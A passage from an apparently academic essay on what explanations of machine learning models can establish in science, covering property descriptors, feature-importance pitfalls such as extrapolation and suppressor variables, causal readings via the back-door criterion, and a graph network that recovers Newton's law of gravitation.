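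Paul Humphreys doubts that frequent success is always enough to make an algorithm reliable, even for predictions. Suppose a face recognition program is almost always right but identifies an innocent person as a suspect. Humphreys argues that a single error like this can be serious enough to make us stop considering the program reliable, although it hardly changes the success rate. Durán finds the challenge compelling, and *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds with conditions under which users should suspend or revise their assessment of an algorithm.

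### Building causal assumptions into the model

Researchers can also try to exclude the wrong structures before training. For example, they could design a network that must first measure signs of disease in the lungs and then base its diagnosis only on those measurements. Such a network could not use posture, so a faithful explanation of it would describe a real feature of the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin grant this, but reply that the researchers assumed the structure when they designed the network, rather than discovering it there. They say the same about two other methods. Researchers can choose training images so that an image's source no longer predicts its diagnosis, or interpret a feature as part of a mechanism only where independent theory supports it. In each case, the researchers are using what they already know about the phenomenon.

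They add that a constraint applies only at the level of detail the researchers specify. The network has to measure signs in the lungs, but it can use calculations that resemble nothing in the body. If the researchers specified every detail, they would have nothing left to learn about the mechanism from the network.

Between these extremes, scientists can learn by combining an assumption with data. A physicist might assume that the attraction between two bodies is proportional to 1/*r*ⁿ, where *r* is the distance between them, and use measurements to find *n*. If the attraction falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, *n* is 2. This result depends on the form she assumed for the law, but she couldn't have found it without the measurements. The researchers with the lung network could similarly discover which of several signs best predicts the disease.

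### Evidence short of proof

Oh and Jin's examples prove that a model can succeed without sharing the structure of its target. Success may still be evidence of shared structure, just as a positive medical test, though sometimes wrong, is evidence of disease if sick people test positive more often than healthy people.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a network relies on real signs of disease, a 40% chance that it relies on a fragile shortcut, and a 10% chance that it relies on a shortcut that works everywhere. The fragile shortcut has an even chance of failing in each new hospital. The network then succeeds in five new hospitals. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that it relies on real signs rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5⁵ + 0.1), or about 82%. The chance of a fragile shortcut falls to 2%, and the chance of a shortcut that works everywhere rises to 16%.

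The model's success is evidence that it relies on real signs, but more successes of the same kind add little. However many hospitals the radiologist adds, the chance of this can't rise above 83%, because a model using the universal shortcut would succeed in all of them too. If she could rule out that shortcut, for instance by testing the model on the ward where every patient has the same posture, the chance would rise to about 98%. In the lamp example, no number of correct predictions favours one model over the other, so someone would have to open the wall to find out which is right.

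Some authors argue that a model's success supports conclusions about what is inside it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large set of changes to the data distribution must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data. For an optimal agent, the causal model is exact. This is a good reason to value success under varied conditions over success on more data of the same kind. The theorem doesn't help with the posture example, because the change that would distinguish the two models never occurs there.

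*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends a weaker form of the no miracles argument, which treats predictive success as support for hidden "quasi-representations". These would count as representations if they were about something. The paper's example is the weather forecasting system GraphCast. Even if the argument is right, a scientist would still have to find the quasi-representations and work out what they correspond to. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that deep learning systems often track real regularities and can achieve a kind of understanding, but one that is "symbolically misaligned" with the target.

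How strongly success counts as evidence also varies between fields. *The probabilistic no miracles argument* (Sprenger, 2015) shows that, for scientific theories, the argument's force depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are. The radiologist's calculation similarly depended on her knowledge of hospitals, which gave her the estimates she needed of how common shortcuts are and how often they fail. This fits Oh and Jin's conclusion that reliability and faithfulness can't support claims about structure on their own. Their argument rules out proof, but it allows them to be strong evidence when scientists have outside knowledge.

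Oh and Jin require a model explanation to meet a condition outside the model before it can count even as a hypothesis about the phenomenon. The explanation must fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems whose structure scientists already know, or be open to an empirical test. The microbiologist can easily meet this condition with a test, because a chemist can make the compound without the group.

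## What an explanation can establish about statistical associations

The microbiologist could claim only that compounds with her chemical group kill bacteria more often than compounds without it, not that the group causes the effect. This statistical association can hold whatever the mechanism behind it is. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) use statistical learning theory to work out when an explanation of a model justifies such a claim. They call the methods suited to this "property descriptors".

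Their example is a question from education research, whether pupils who are good at language are also good at maths. The data, from two Portuguese schools, contain pupils' grades in Portuguese and maths (from 0 to 20) and 30 other variables, such as age and parents' education.

### Models whose parts stand for something

The traditional approach is to fit a straight line,

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*X*ₚ + ε

where *Y* is the maths grade, *X*ₚ is the Portuguese grade and ε is noise. The fitted slope β₁ is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. Pupils who are one point better in Portuguese are therefore about three quarters of a point better in maths on average. The fitted β₀ of 0.80 is the expected maths grade of a pupil with a zero in Portuguese.

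Every part of this equation except the noise stands for something about the pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues call this elementwise representation. Newton's model of the Earth and the moon also has it, with variables for the two bodies, an equation for their attraction, and parameters for their masses and the gravitational constant. Scientists build such models by choosing a few variables and simple relationships.

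The disadvantage is that the simple relationships may be wrong. On pupils held out of training, the straight line had a mean squared error of 16.0. A three-layer neural network that used all the variables reduced this to 8.9, or roughly from a typical error of four grade points to three. A linear model with all the variables had a mean squared error of 12.4, so the network's flexibility accounts for only about half of the improvement.

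The network's weights can't be interpreted like the slope of 0.77, because a given weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other weights. Some researchers hope to find, with closer study, that parts of a network stand for concepts. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt this because single units often respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and because some common training techniques are designed to discourage networks from keeping concepts in separate units.

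### What the whole network represents

A network can represent something as a whole even when its individual parts mean nothing. Freiesleben and colleagues call this holistic representation. What the network represents depends on the loss function researchers use to train it.

Suppose many pupils have exactly the same values *x* for all the input variables but different maths grades. The model has to predict a single number *c* for all of them. Its average squared error is

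E[(*Y* − *c*)² | *X* = *x*] = Var(*Y* | *X* = *x*) + (E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] − *c*)²

where E[…] stands for an average and the vertical bar means "among cases with". The first term on the right is the spread of these pupils' grades, which no prediction can change. The second term is zero when *c* is their average grade. The best possible predictor under squared error is therefore *m*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. Other loss functions have different best predictors.

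| Loss function | What the best predictor returns for inputs *x* |
|---|---|
| Squared error | The average outcome |
| Absolute error | The median outcome |
| Share of wrong classifications | The most probable class |
| Cross-entropy | The probability of each class |

When the inputs do not fully determine the outcome, the best predictor *m* replaces *f* in the chain from *f* to *h* to *g*. For example, microbiologists who train a network with cross-entropy approximate the probability that a compound with a given structure kills bacteria.

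A trained network *h* only approximates *m*, and its test error does not show how closely. The error of 8.9 combines the spread of grades among similar pupils with the network's distance from the best predictor. If similar pupils get very different grades, even the best predictor would have a high error.

### From a question to an estimate

Scientists usually want to know something simpler than the whole of *m*. In an earlier version of their paper, Freiesleben and colleagues give five steps for getting from a question to an answer. (The published version merges the second and third.)

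The first step is to state the question as a quantity. For example, "How are language and maths skills related?" becomes "What is the average maths grade of pupils with a given Portuguese grade?", or E[*Y* | *X*ₚ]. An explanation can be right or wrong about this quantity, but it is hard to say what would make an answer to "Which features are important?" correct.

Next, the scientist checks whether the best predictor could answer the question, and what else she would need to know. The best predictor *m* uses the Portuguese grade and all the other variables, so she has to average over the others:

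E[*Y* | *X*ₚ] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*ₚ]

To do this, she needs to know how the other variables are distributed among pupils with each Portuguese grade. The question is identifiable if she can calculate the answer from *m* and such knowledge. A question about pupils' motivation would not be identifiable if nobody had recorded anything about it.

The third step turns this calculation into a method that she can apply to any model. For the trained network *h*, the method returns

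*g*(*x*ₚ) = E[*h*(*X*) | *X*ₚ = *x*ₚ]

A conditional partial dependence plot, or M-plot, shows the network's average maths prediction for pupils with each possible Portuguese grade. Suppose half of the pupils with a 12 in Portuguese study a lot, and the network predicts a 13 in maths for them and a 9 for the other half. The plot's value at 12 is then 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 9 = 11.

Freiesleben and colleagues require a property descriptor to be continuous, so that a model close to the best predictor yields an answer close to the right one. The conditional plot meets this requirement because averaging the network's errors cannot make them larger overall. If *h* is close to *m* for most pupils, the plot will be approximately right at common grades, but it may be badly wrong at rare ones.

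In the fourth step, the scientist estimates *g* from a limited number of pupils. She could average the network's predictions for the pupils with each Portuguese grade, but few pupils have some of the grades. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore added six copies of the data in which they shifted every Portuguese grade up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. They justified this by noting that pupils' performance varies from day to day and teachers grade inconsistently. In the resulting plot, maths grades depend on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17.

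The last step is to quantify the uncertainty, which has two sources. *Model error* is the difference between *g*(*m*), the description of the best predictor, and *g*(*h*), the description of the trained network. *Estimation error* is the difference between *g*(*h*) and what the scientist calculates from her limited data. More data for evaluating the network reduces the estimation error but not the model error.

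Freiesleben and colleagues estimated both by retraining the network on resampled data and observing how much the plot changed. Most of the uncertainty came from model error. The confidence intervals were narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but so wide outside this range that the true average could be far from the estimate. The flat ends of the plot are therefore weak evidence that the association disappears there.

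### What the intervals assume

These intervals are valid only if the training procedure is unbiased, meaning that the networks it produces, averaged over many samples, would equal the best predictor. In the earlier version, Freiesleben and colleagues call this a strong assumption and "unfortunately not testable". Retraining shows how much the networks differ from one another, but not an error they all share. The ridge penalty caused such an error when it made a hundred models agree on a wrong ranking.

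The assumption is also unlikely to hold exactly, because researchers often accept some bias in return for less variance, and the trade-off that is best for overall accuracy may not be best for a particular plot. The published version mentions statistical corrections that can reduce the bias. Without them, it seems safer to treat the intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

The theory also assumes that the cases are independent draws from a single population, so it supports conclusions only about pupils like those in the two schools. It works best when the inputs are variables that scientists have questions about, unlike the individual pixels of an X-ray. Freiesleben and colleagues consider translating between inputs like pixels and meaningful concepts one of the most pressing problems in the field.

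Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is an association. The plot does not show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths grade.

### Whether the network is needed

A scientist could answer the question about grades without a network, by averaging the maths grades of pupils with each Portuguese grade. The microbiologist could count how many compounds with and without the chemical group she was studying killed bacteria. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that scientists may have access to a powerful model but not to its training data, or may have trained a model for prediction and want to learn more from it with little extra work. Early comparisons suggest that statistical methods designed to estimate a chosen quantity directly may be better for standard tasks such as measuring a feature's importance.

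A flexible model is more useful for questions that involve many variables at once, such as whether the Portuguese grade contains information about maths that the other variables lack. Simple averages can't answer this because almost no two pupils share all the other variables. Freiesleben and colleagues used conditional feature importance, which replaces the Portuguese grade with values that are plausible given a pupil's other variables and measures how much worse the predictions become. The 90% confidence interval for the loss of accuracy did not include zero, so the grade seems to contain such information.

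The conditional plot and conditional feature importance can disagree about a variable without either being wrong, because they estimate different quantities. Two methods that estimate the same quantity, however, must converge to the same result given enough data. When explanation methods disagree, it makes sense to check first whether they estimate the same quantity.

### Realistic and impossible inputs

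Many popular methods ignore which input values occur together. An ordinary partial dependence plot sets every pupil's Portuguese grade to 12, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the predictions. If only a quarter of all pupils study a lot, the result in the earlier example is 0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 9 = 10, instead of 11. This is the average prediction for an imaginary group of pupils who have a 12 in Portuguese but the study habits of the whole school. Statisticians call this approach marginal sampling, as opposed to conditional sampling, which only combines values that occur together.

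Permutation importance also uses marginal sampling. It shuffles one feature's values among all cases and measures how much the model's error increases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, so the measured importance depends partly on the model's predictions for them, which nothing in the training data determined.

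Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters by simulating data from a known linear equation with ten features. Five features had the same coefficient, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With 2,000 observations, random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger coefficient. Linear models ranked all the features correctly, because a linear model stays accurate outside the range of the data if the true relationship is linear.

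The problem came from extrapolation. In a simpler test, only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome. A random forest learned this well where it had data, but in regions without data its predictions also depended on the second feature. Shuffling moved many cases into those regions, so the irrelevant feature appeared important.

Researchers can avoid this by drawing a feature's new values conditionally on the other features, or by retraining the model after shuffling or removing the feature. Both methods require at least one more model, either of the outcome or of how the features occur together. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but quite low after retraining. The retrained model can use other features in place of temperature, so the low ranking does not necessarily mean that temperature and rentals are unrelated.

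More recently, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, proposed three methods that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

Marginal sampling is still appropriate for some purposes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares interventional Shapley values, which use marginal sampling, with observational Shapley values, which use conditional sampling. ("Interventional" here refers to changing the model's inputs, not anything in the world.) The paper argues that the right choice depends on whether the goal is to understand the model or the data.

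A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the model. Using real loan data, Chen and colleagues changed applicants' features to average values, starting with each method's highest-ranked feature. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The observational version also gives credit to features that the model does not use but that are correlated with ones it does, and changing those has no effect on the prediction. In a health survey, it even gave credit to body mass index in a model that did not take it as an input.

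In biology, giving credit to features that the model ignores can be an advantage. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them, chosen at random. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it also gave credit to the ignored genes. But interventional values worked about as well with a linear model that spread weight over correlated genes, and took seconds to compute instead of hours. Sharing credit among correlated genes helped, whether the explanation method or the model did it. Neither approach distinguishes genes that drive the response from genes that are only correlated with it.

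Conditional sampling also helps when equally accurate models rank their inputs differently. If two inputs are always equal, the conditional plot is the same whichever one a model uses, because the models differ only on cases that never occur.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can improve a model's predictions without being related to the outcome on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In a simple example, the outcome *y* equals a signal *z*, and there are two measurements. The first, *x*₁ = *z* + *d*, mixes the signal with an independent disturbance *d*, and the second, *x*₂ = *d*, records only the disturbance. The best predictor of *y* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *z* and is always right. If *z* and *d* are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases.

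| Outcome *y* = *z* | Disturbance *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Prediction *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Each value of *x*₂ occurs equally often with both outcomes, so *x*₂ on its own is unrelated to *y* and doesn't help predict it. But among cases with the same *x*₁, *x*₂ is associated with *y*. When *x*₁ is 0, for example, *y* always has the opposite sign to *x*₂. Both claims are about the world, but it would be false to infer from the model's weight of −1 that high values of *x*₂ tend to go with low values of *y* overall.

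Many explanation methods can lead us to this false inference. Shuffling *x*₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, whereas always predicting 0 gives an error of only 1. An ordinary partial dependence plot for *x*₂ slopes downwards. In the second row of the table, SHAP with marginal sampling attributes all of the prediction to *x*₂ and none to *x*₁. But the conditional partial dependence plot for *x*₂ is flat at zero, because the average prediction is 0 for both values of *x*₂.

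*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what common methods return in a more general version of this example. Gradients, permutation importance, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and ordinary partial dependence plots all gave the suppressor some importance. So did SHAP, even with conditional sampling. Looking only at the highest-ranked features would not solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. The conditional plot gave the suppressor exactly zero, as did a method called Pattern, which calculates the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the table, this covariance is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂.

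Age, for example, could be a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model can predict the disease better by adjusting blood pressure for age. A doctor who saw age near the top of a list of important features might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older or younger people.

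Haufe and colleagues therefore propose testing explanation methods for the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the outcome on their own. They conclude that methods without it cannot be relied on for scientific discovery. They add that simple models don't avoid the problem. The weights in *x*₁ − *x*₂ are easy to read, but interpreting them correctly requires knowing how the inputs are related. If the inputs were independent, the same weights would show that each contributed its own information about the outcome.

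This is a strong argument against treating an importance score as evidence of a simple association. But the property is too strict as a general requirement for scientific discovery. If people flip the two switches of a staircase lamp at random, neither switch alone is associated with whether the lamp is on, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both switches zero importance. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear example, and they note that conditional plots can be misleading when features interact. In the blood pressure example, a doctor also needs to know that the same reading means different things at different ages. Whether age should count as important depends on the question, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues want scientists to state the question first.

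The microbiologist's chemical group could be a suppressor. Suppose a compound kills bacteria if the rest of the molecule, without the group, dissolves easily in fat. If the network estimates how easily the whole molecule dissolves, it has to subtract the group's contribution. A heatmap could then correctly colour the group, even though compounds with the group kill bacteria no more often than compounds without it. She can check whether the group is associated with killing bacteria by counting how many compounds in her collection do so with and without it.

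## From associations to causes

Suppose the microbiologist finds that compounds with the group kill bacteria more often. The group may cause this, or it may just be common in compounds that kill bacteria for another reason. She can't settle this by deleting the group from a compound's description and seeing how her network's prediction changes, because that changes only the network's input, not the compound.

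### Changing an input and changing the world

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the corresponding inputs to an algorithm. The two normally have the same values, but a researcher can change an input without changing the object. The inputs always cause the output, because the computer calculates the output from them. This is true even when the true features are effects of what the algorithm predicts, such as signs of a disease on an X-ray.

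A teacher, for example, could train a model that uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. Entering a higher grade raises the estimate, but giving a student a few extra points doesn't change how long she studied.

When someone intervenes on *X* in the world by setting it to *x*, which Judea Pearl writes as do(*X* = *x*), *X* no longer depends on its usual causes. E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] is the average of *Y* among cases in which *X* happens to be *x*, whereas E[*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)] is the average *Y* would have if someone set *X* to *x* in every case. The two can differ if *X* and *Y* have a common cause, called a confounder. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ice cream sales and drownings. Both increase in warm weather, so a model can predict more drownings when someone enters higher ice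 cream sales, even though the sales don't cause drownings.

### One confounder and two faithful explanations

The microbiologist's group could be partly like the ice cream. Let *X* be 1 if a compound has the group and 0 if it doesn't. Let *C* be 1 if the molecule is built around a particular core, which half of the compounds have. Chemists added the group to 80% of the compounds with the core but only 20% of the others. The probability that a compound kills bacteria is

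E[*Y*] = 0.1 + 0.2*X* + 0.5*C*

Adding the group therefore raises the probability by 0.2, whether or not the compound has the core. The numbers for a typical collection of 1,000 compounds would be as follows.

| Core | Group | Compounds | Compounds that kill bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Yes | No | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| No | Yes | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| No | No | 400 | 40 (10%) |

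Of the 500 compounds with the group, 350 kill bacteria (70%). Of the 500 without it, 100 do (20%). The difference is 0.5 instead of 0.2 because most compounds with the group also have the core.

Suppose the microbiologist trains two networks, and both learn these probabilities perfectly. One takes the group and the core as inputs, and the other takes only the group. She draws an ordinary partial dependence plot for each network by setting the group to present in every compound and averaging the predictions, then doing the same with the group set to absent.

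| Inputs to the network | Average with group present | Average with group absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group and core | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Group only | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both plots describe their networks exactly, and each network makes the best possible predictions from its inputs. Only the network that also has the core as an input gives the causal effect. If the group had no effect, the other network would still show a difference of 0.3.

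A conditional partial dependence plot would show 0.5 for both networks, because it estimates the association.

### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

The plot for the network with both inputs is right for a reason that Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, call a curious coincidence. Let *Z* stand for all the inputs other than *X*. The partial dependence of a model *h* on *X* is

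PD(*x*) = Σ *h*(*x*, *z*) P(*Z* = *z*)

where the sum runs over all values *z* of the other inputs. In 1993, Pearl published a formula for calculating a causal effect from data that nobody obtained by experiment:

E[*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)] = Σ E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Z* = *z*] P(*Z* = *z*)

If the model returns the average outcome for its inputs, as the best predictor under squared error does, the right-hand sides are identical. But Pearl's formula gives the causal effect only if *Z* satisfies the back-door condition, which has two parts:

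- No variable in *Z* is an effect of *X*.
- *Z* blocks every back-door path between *X* and *Y*. A back-door path is a series of causal arrows, pointing in either direction, that connects *X* to *Y* and begins with an arrow into *X*.

In the example, the only back-door path is group ← core → killing bacteria. Comparing compounds that all have the core, or that all lack it, blocks this path because the core then can't account for any remaining difference.

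Including more variables does not always help. A variable is a collider on a path if two of the path's arrows point into it. A collider blocks the path, but comparing cases that share its value opens the path.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose averages 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten and 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 fits both a diabetic who ate nothing and a healthy person who ate 100 grams. So among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes, and Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective. Breakfast is a suppressor here, and the back-door condition fails because glucose is an effect of breakfast.

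Martin and Haufe propose calculating each feature's importance as if someone had set the other features by intervention. This requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. With this method, breakfast gets no importance, but glucose still gets some, although it is a symptom of diabetes in this example. So even the corrected values don't show what would happen if a doctor changed a feature.

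Zhao and Hastie apply their result to data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. The partial dependence plots suggest that air pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a high level, where prices drop. To interpret this causally, they have to assume that pollution doesn't affect the other inputs and that those inputs block all the back-door paths. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to a remaining confounder.

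When another input is an effect of *X*, holding it fixed can remove part of *X*'s effect. Houses farther from the city's employment centres cost more on average, but with the other inputs held fixed, the model predicted slightly lower prices for them. One possible reason is that central areas have more crime, which lowers prices, and crime is among the inputs held fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence plots give direct effects on a model's output, and uses an explicit causal model to obtain total effects.

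Scientists may not need a complete causal graph if they only want to know which inputs are causes. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, changing an input alters a model's predictions on average if and only if the corresponding feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The model must match the probabilities in the data exactly, the data must reflect every causal link, no relevant variable may be missing, and no input may be an effect of the outcome. A biologist who predicts a protein from gene activity may be able to confirm the last condition without knowing how the genes affect one another, but she can rarely be sure that no relevant variable is missing.

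### Models built for causal inference

Stefan Buijsman argues in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that machine learning can provide causal explanations if researchers build the models for that purpose. He relies on a causal account of explanation like Woodward's, so a model that identifies causes and the strength of their effects supplies what an explanation needs.

Researchers can first use machine learning to look for the causal graph. Some methods test which variables become independent when others are held fixed, and remove the arrows that the results rule out. Often several graphs fit the results equally well. With only two variables, for example, independence tests can't show which one causes the other. Other methods always return a complete graph by scoring how well candidate graphs fit the data, but they make mistakes. In one test Buijsman describes, a method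 found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. It also included a particular false arrow in 95 of the 100 runs.

Once researchers have a graph, they can estimate the strength of an effect with double machine learning. In the example with the core, one model uses the core to predict whether a compound has the group, and another uses it to predict whether the compound kills bacteria. For compounds with the core, the predicted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.76. A compound that also has the group counts as 1, which is 0.2 above the first prediction, and its probability of killing bacteria is 0.04 above the second. Dividing 0.04 by 0.2 gives the causal effect, 0.2. The other three rows of the table give the same result.

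Buijsman says that ordinary predictive models give biased estimates of causal effects because they don't account for how the other variables influence the supposed cause. This is a serious problem for models trained on limited data, which may attribute some of the core's effect to the group. But not every predictive model has this bias, since the perfect network with both inputs gave exactly 0.2.

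Buijsman's main scientific example is a 2022 study of chemicals used to disperse oil spills. Cao and colleagues drew a causal graph based on their own assumptions, then used double machine learning to estimate the strength of the effects. The dispersants slowed the breakdown of oil by microbes in less salty water and sped it up in saltier water. Buijsman rightly notes that all causal inference needs such assumptions, but they mean that the explanation does not come from the data alone.

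He also thinks ordinary predictive models can lead to causal explanations. Researchers can extract a network's structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others, and test them by intervening on the network's internal parts. In 2023, Wu and colleagues did this for Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, as it judged whether a price lies in a given range. Equations with at most two intermediate variables matched the model's behaviour in 85% of the test cases. If the variables stand for physical quantities, scientists can treat such equations as a candidate explanation of the phenomenon.

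Buijsman expects many of these candidates to be wrong. Equations extracted from the pneumonia model would imply that asthma lowers the risk of death, and those from a climate network might violate the conservation of energy. Adding the missing variables may help, but an ordinary predictor still doesn't represent how its inputs cause one another. He therefore regards the equations as a starting point for research that includes real-world interventions.

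### Counterfactual explanations as causal inference

Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic about explanation methods. They accept that heatmaps and SHAP reveal which regularity a model tracks but not whether it is causal. They claim that scientists can use counterfactual explanations to find out. If changing one input changes the prediction while all background conditions stay the same, a scientist might infer that the relationship is causal.

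The network with only the group as an input is a counterexample. Suppose it predicts that a compound kills bacteria when its estimated probability is above 0.5. Removing the group lowers this estimate from 0.7 to 0.2 and flips the prediction. But a compound with both the group and the core would actually still have a 60% chance of killing bacteria if the group were removed. The network with both inputs correctly shows that removing the group would not flip the prediction for any compound, whereas removing the core from this compound would.

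Zednik and Boelsen grant that such inferences are insecure in science because models can be false. However, the network whose only input is the group isn't false, since 70% and 20% are the true rates. The inference fails because a researcher can hold fixed only the background conditions that are inputs to the network, and the core is not one of them. Counterfactual explanations have no advantage over SHAP here, because both methods only change inputs. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) also denies that counterfactual explanations are counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

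The example doesn't undermine their more modest claim that counterfactual explanations can suggest causal hypotheses. They imagine a model of diabetes whose predicted risk falls only when a patient both loses weight and no longer has sleep apnoea. That pattern could lead researchers to test whether excess weight causes diabetes mainly in people with sleep apnoea.

### Causal readings in recent research

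Many scientists still interpret attributions causally without checking these conditions. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* warns that medical researchers often describe important features as causes of disease, sometimes without noticing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that most attribution methods measure associations, and that researchers rarely state the assumptions needed to interpret them causally.

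Biologists can sometimes compare these readings with real interventions. Geneformer is a network trained on gene activity in millions of single cells. Its attention weights determine how much it draws on one gene when it processes another, and some researchers interpret high weights as signs that one gene regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this interpretation in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, using data from experiments in which biologists reduced the activity of one gene at a time and measured which others changed.

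The attention weights predicted the affected genes with an AUC of 0.70, no better than simple correlations. A gene's variance predicted them with an AUC of 0.88, even though it contains no information about which gene the biologists had turned down. Adding the attention weights to such simple measures did not improve the predictions. In another cell type, attention did better than correlation (0.75 against 0.66), but variance reached 0.87. The weights therefore seem to be poor evidence of what a particular gene does to others, although Kendiukhov notes that predicting which genes respond is not the same as identifying direct regulation.

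For most real cells, nobody has a complete and correct map of gene regulation to check attributions against. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated 128 genes with known regulatory links. They found that conclusions about what a model had learned depended strongly on the biological reference and baselines they used.

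Other researchers try to estimate causal effects directly. *FADO* (2026) trains a network on artificial datasets from known causal models to estimate, from new observational data, what would happen if someone changed a feature. The network gave better explanations than standard attribution methods in several settings with confounders or colliders. But it still needs assumptions. If the microbiologist records only the group and the outcome, her data look exactly as they would if the core didn't matter and the group raised the probability by 0.5. Any method that uses only these data must give the same answer in both cases, so its answer depends on assumptions built into the method or its training.

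### What has to come from outside the model

The microbiologist could get the missing information from a causal graph. If she asks the chemists how they decided where to add the group, she may learn that they preferred compounds with a certain core. She can then include the core as an input. Researchers can also learn a graph from data. *From Images to Insights* (2025) does this to estimate how climate affects where species occur, but the accuracy of such estimates depends on the accuracy of the learned graph.

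She could also compare collections from different laboratories. If another laboratory added the group to half of the compounds with the core and half of those without it, the association would be 0.2 instead of 0.5. If a third had the opposite preference from the first, adding the group to 20% of compounds with the core and 80% of the others, the association would be −0.1. She could infer from these differences that the association isn't simply the group's effect. *Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* (2026) describes a similar approach for climate data, which looks for causal structure that different seasons or climate regimes share. Such comparisons help only if the relevant conditions vary. If every laboratory had the first one's preference, the association would be 0.5 in every collection.

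A chemist who runs an experiment doesn't need to know about the core. If she decides at random which compounds get the group, the core no longer influences which ones have it, and the difference between the two sets will be close to 0.2. She still has to make sure that adding the group doesn't introduce something else that kills bacteria, such as traces of a solvent.

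## Whether networks contain the laws of the systems they predict

The microbiologist can't compare her network with the true mechanism, because nobody knows it yet. Physicists can make this comparison for planetary orbits because they know the law of gravitation. They can also make it to some extent for particle collisions and proteins. Experiments on networks trained to predict such systems can show whether a network that predicts well has also learned the underlying law or mechanism.

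### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used NASA's records of the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and kept the last three for checking.

Their model was a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and links every pair, making 465 links. For each link, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and returns a vector. To predict a body's acceleration, the model adds up the vectors for that body and divides the total by an adjustable number specific to it. Since acceleration is force divided by mass, each vector corresponds to a force and each adjustable number to a mass. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already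 used this correspondence.

The trained model predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%. Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Their program combined the inputs by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and rewarded formulas that gained a lot of accuracy for little extra complexity. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the best was

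**F** = −*G* *M*₁*M*₂ **r** / *r*³

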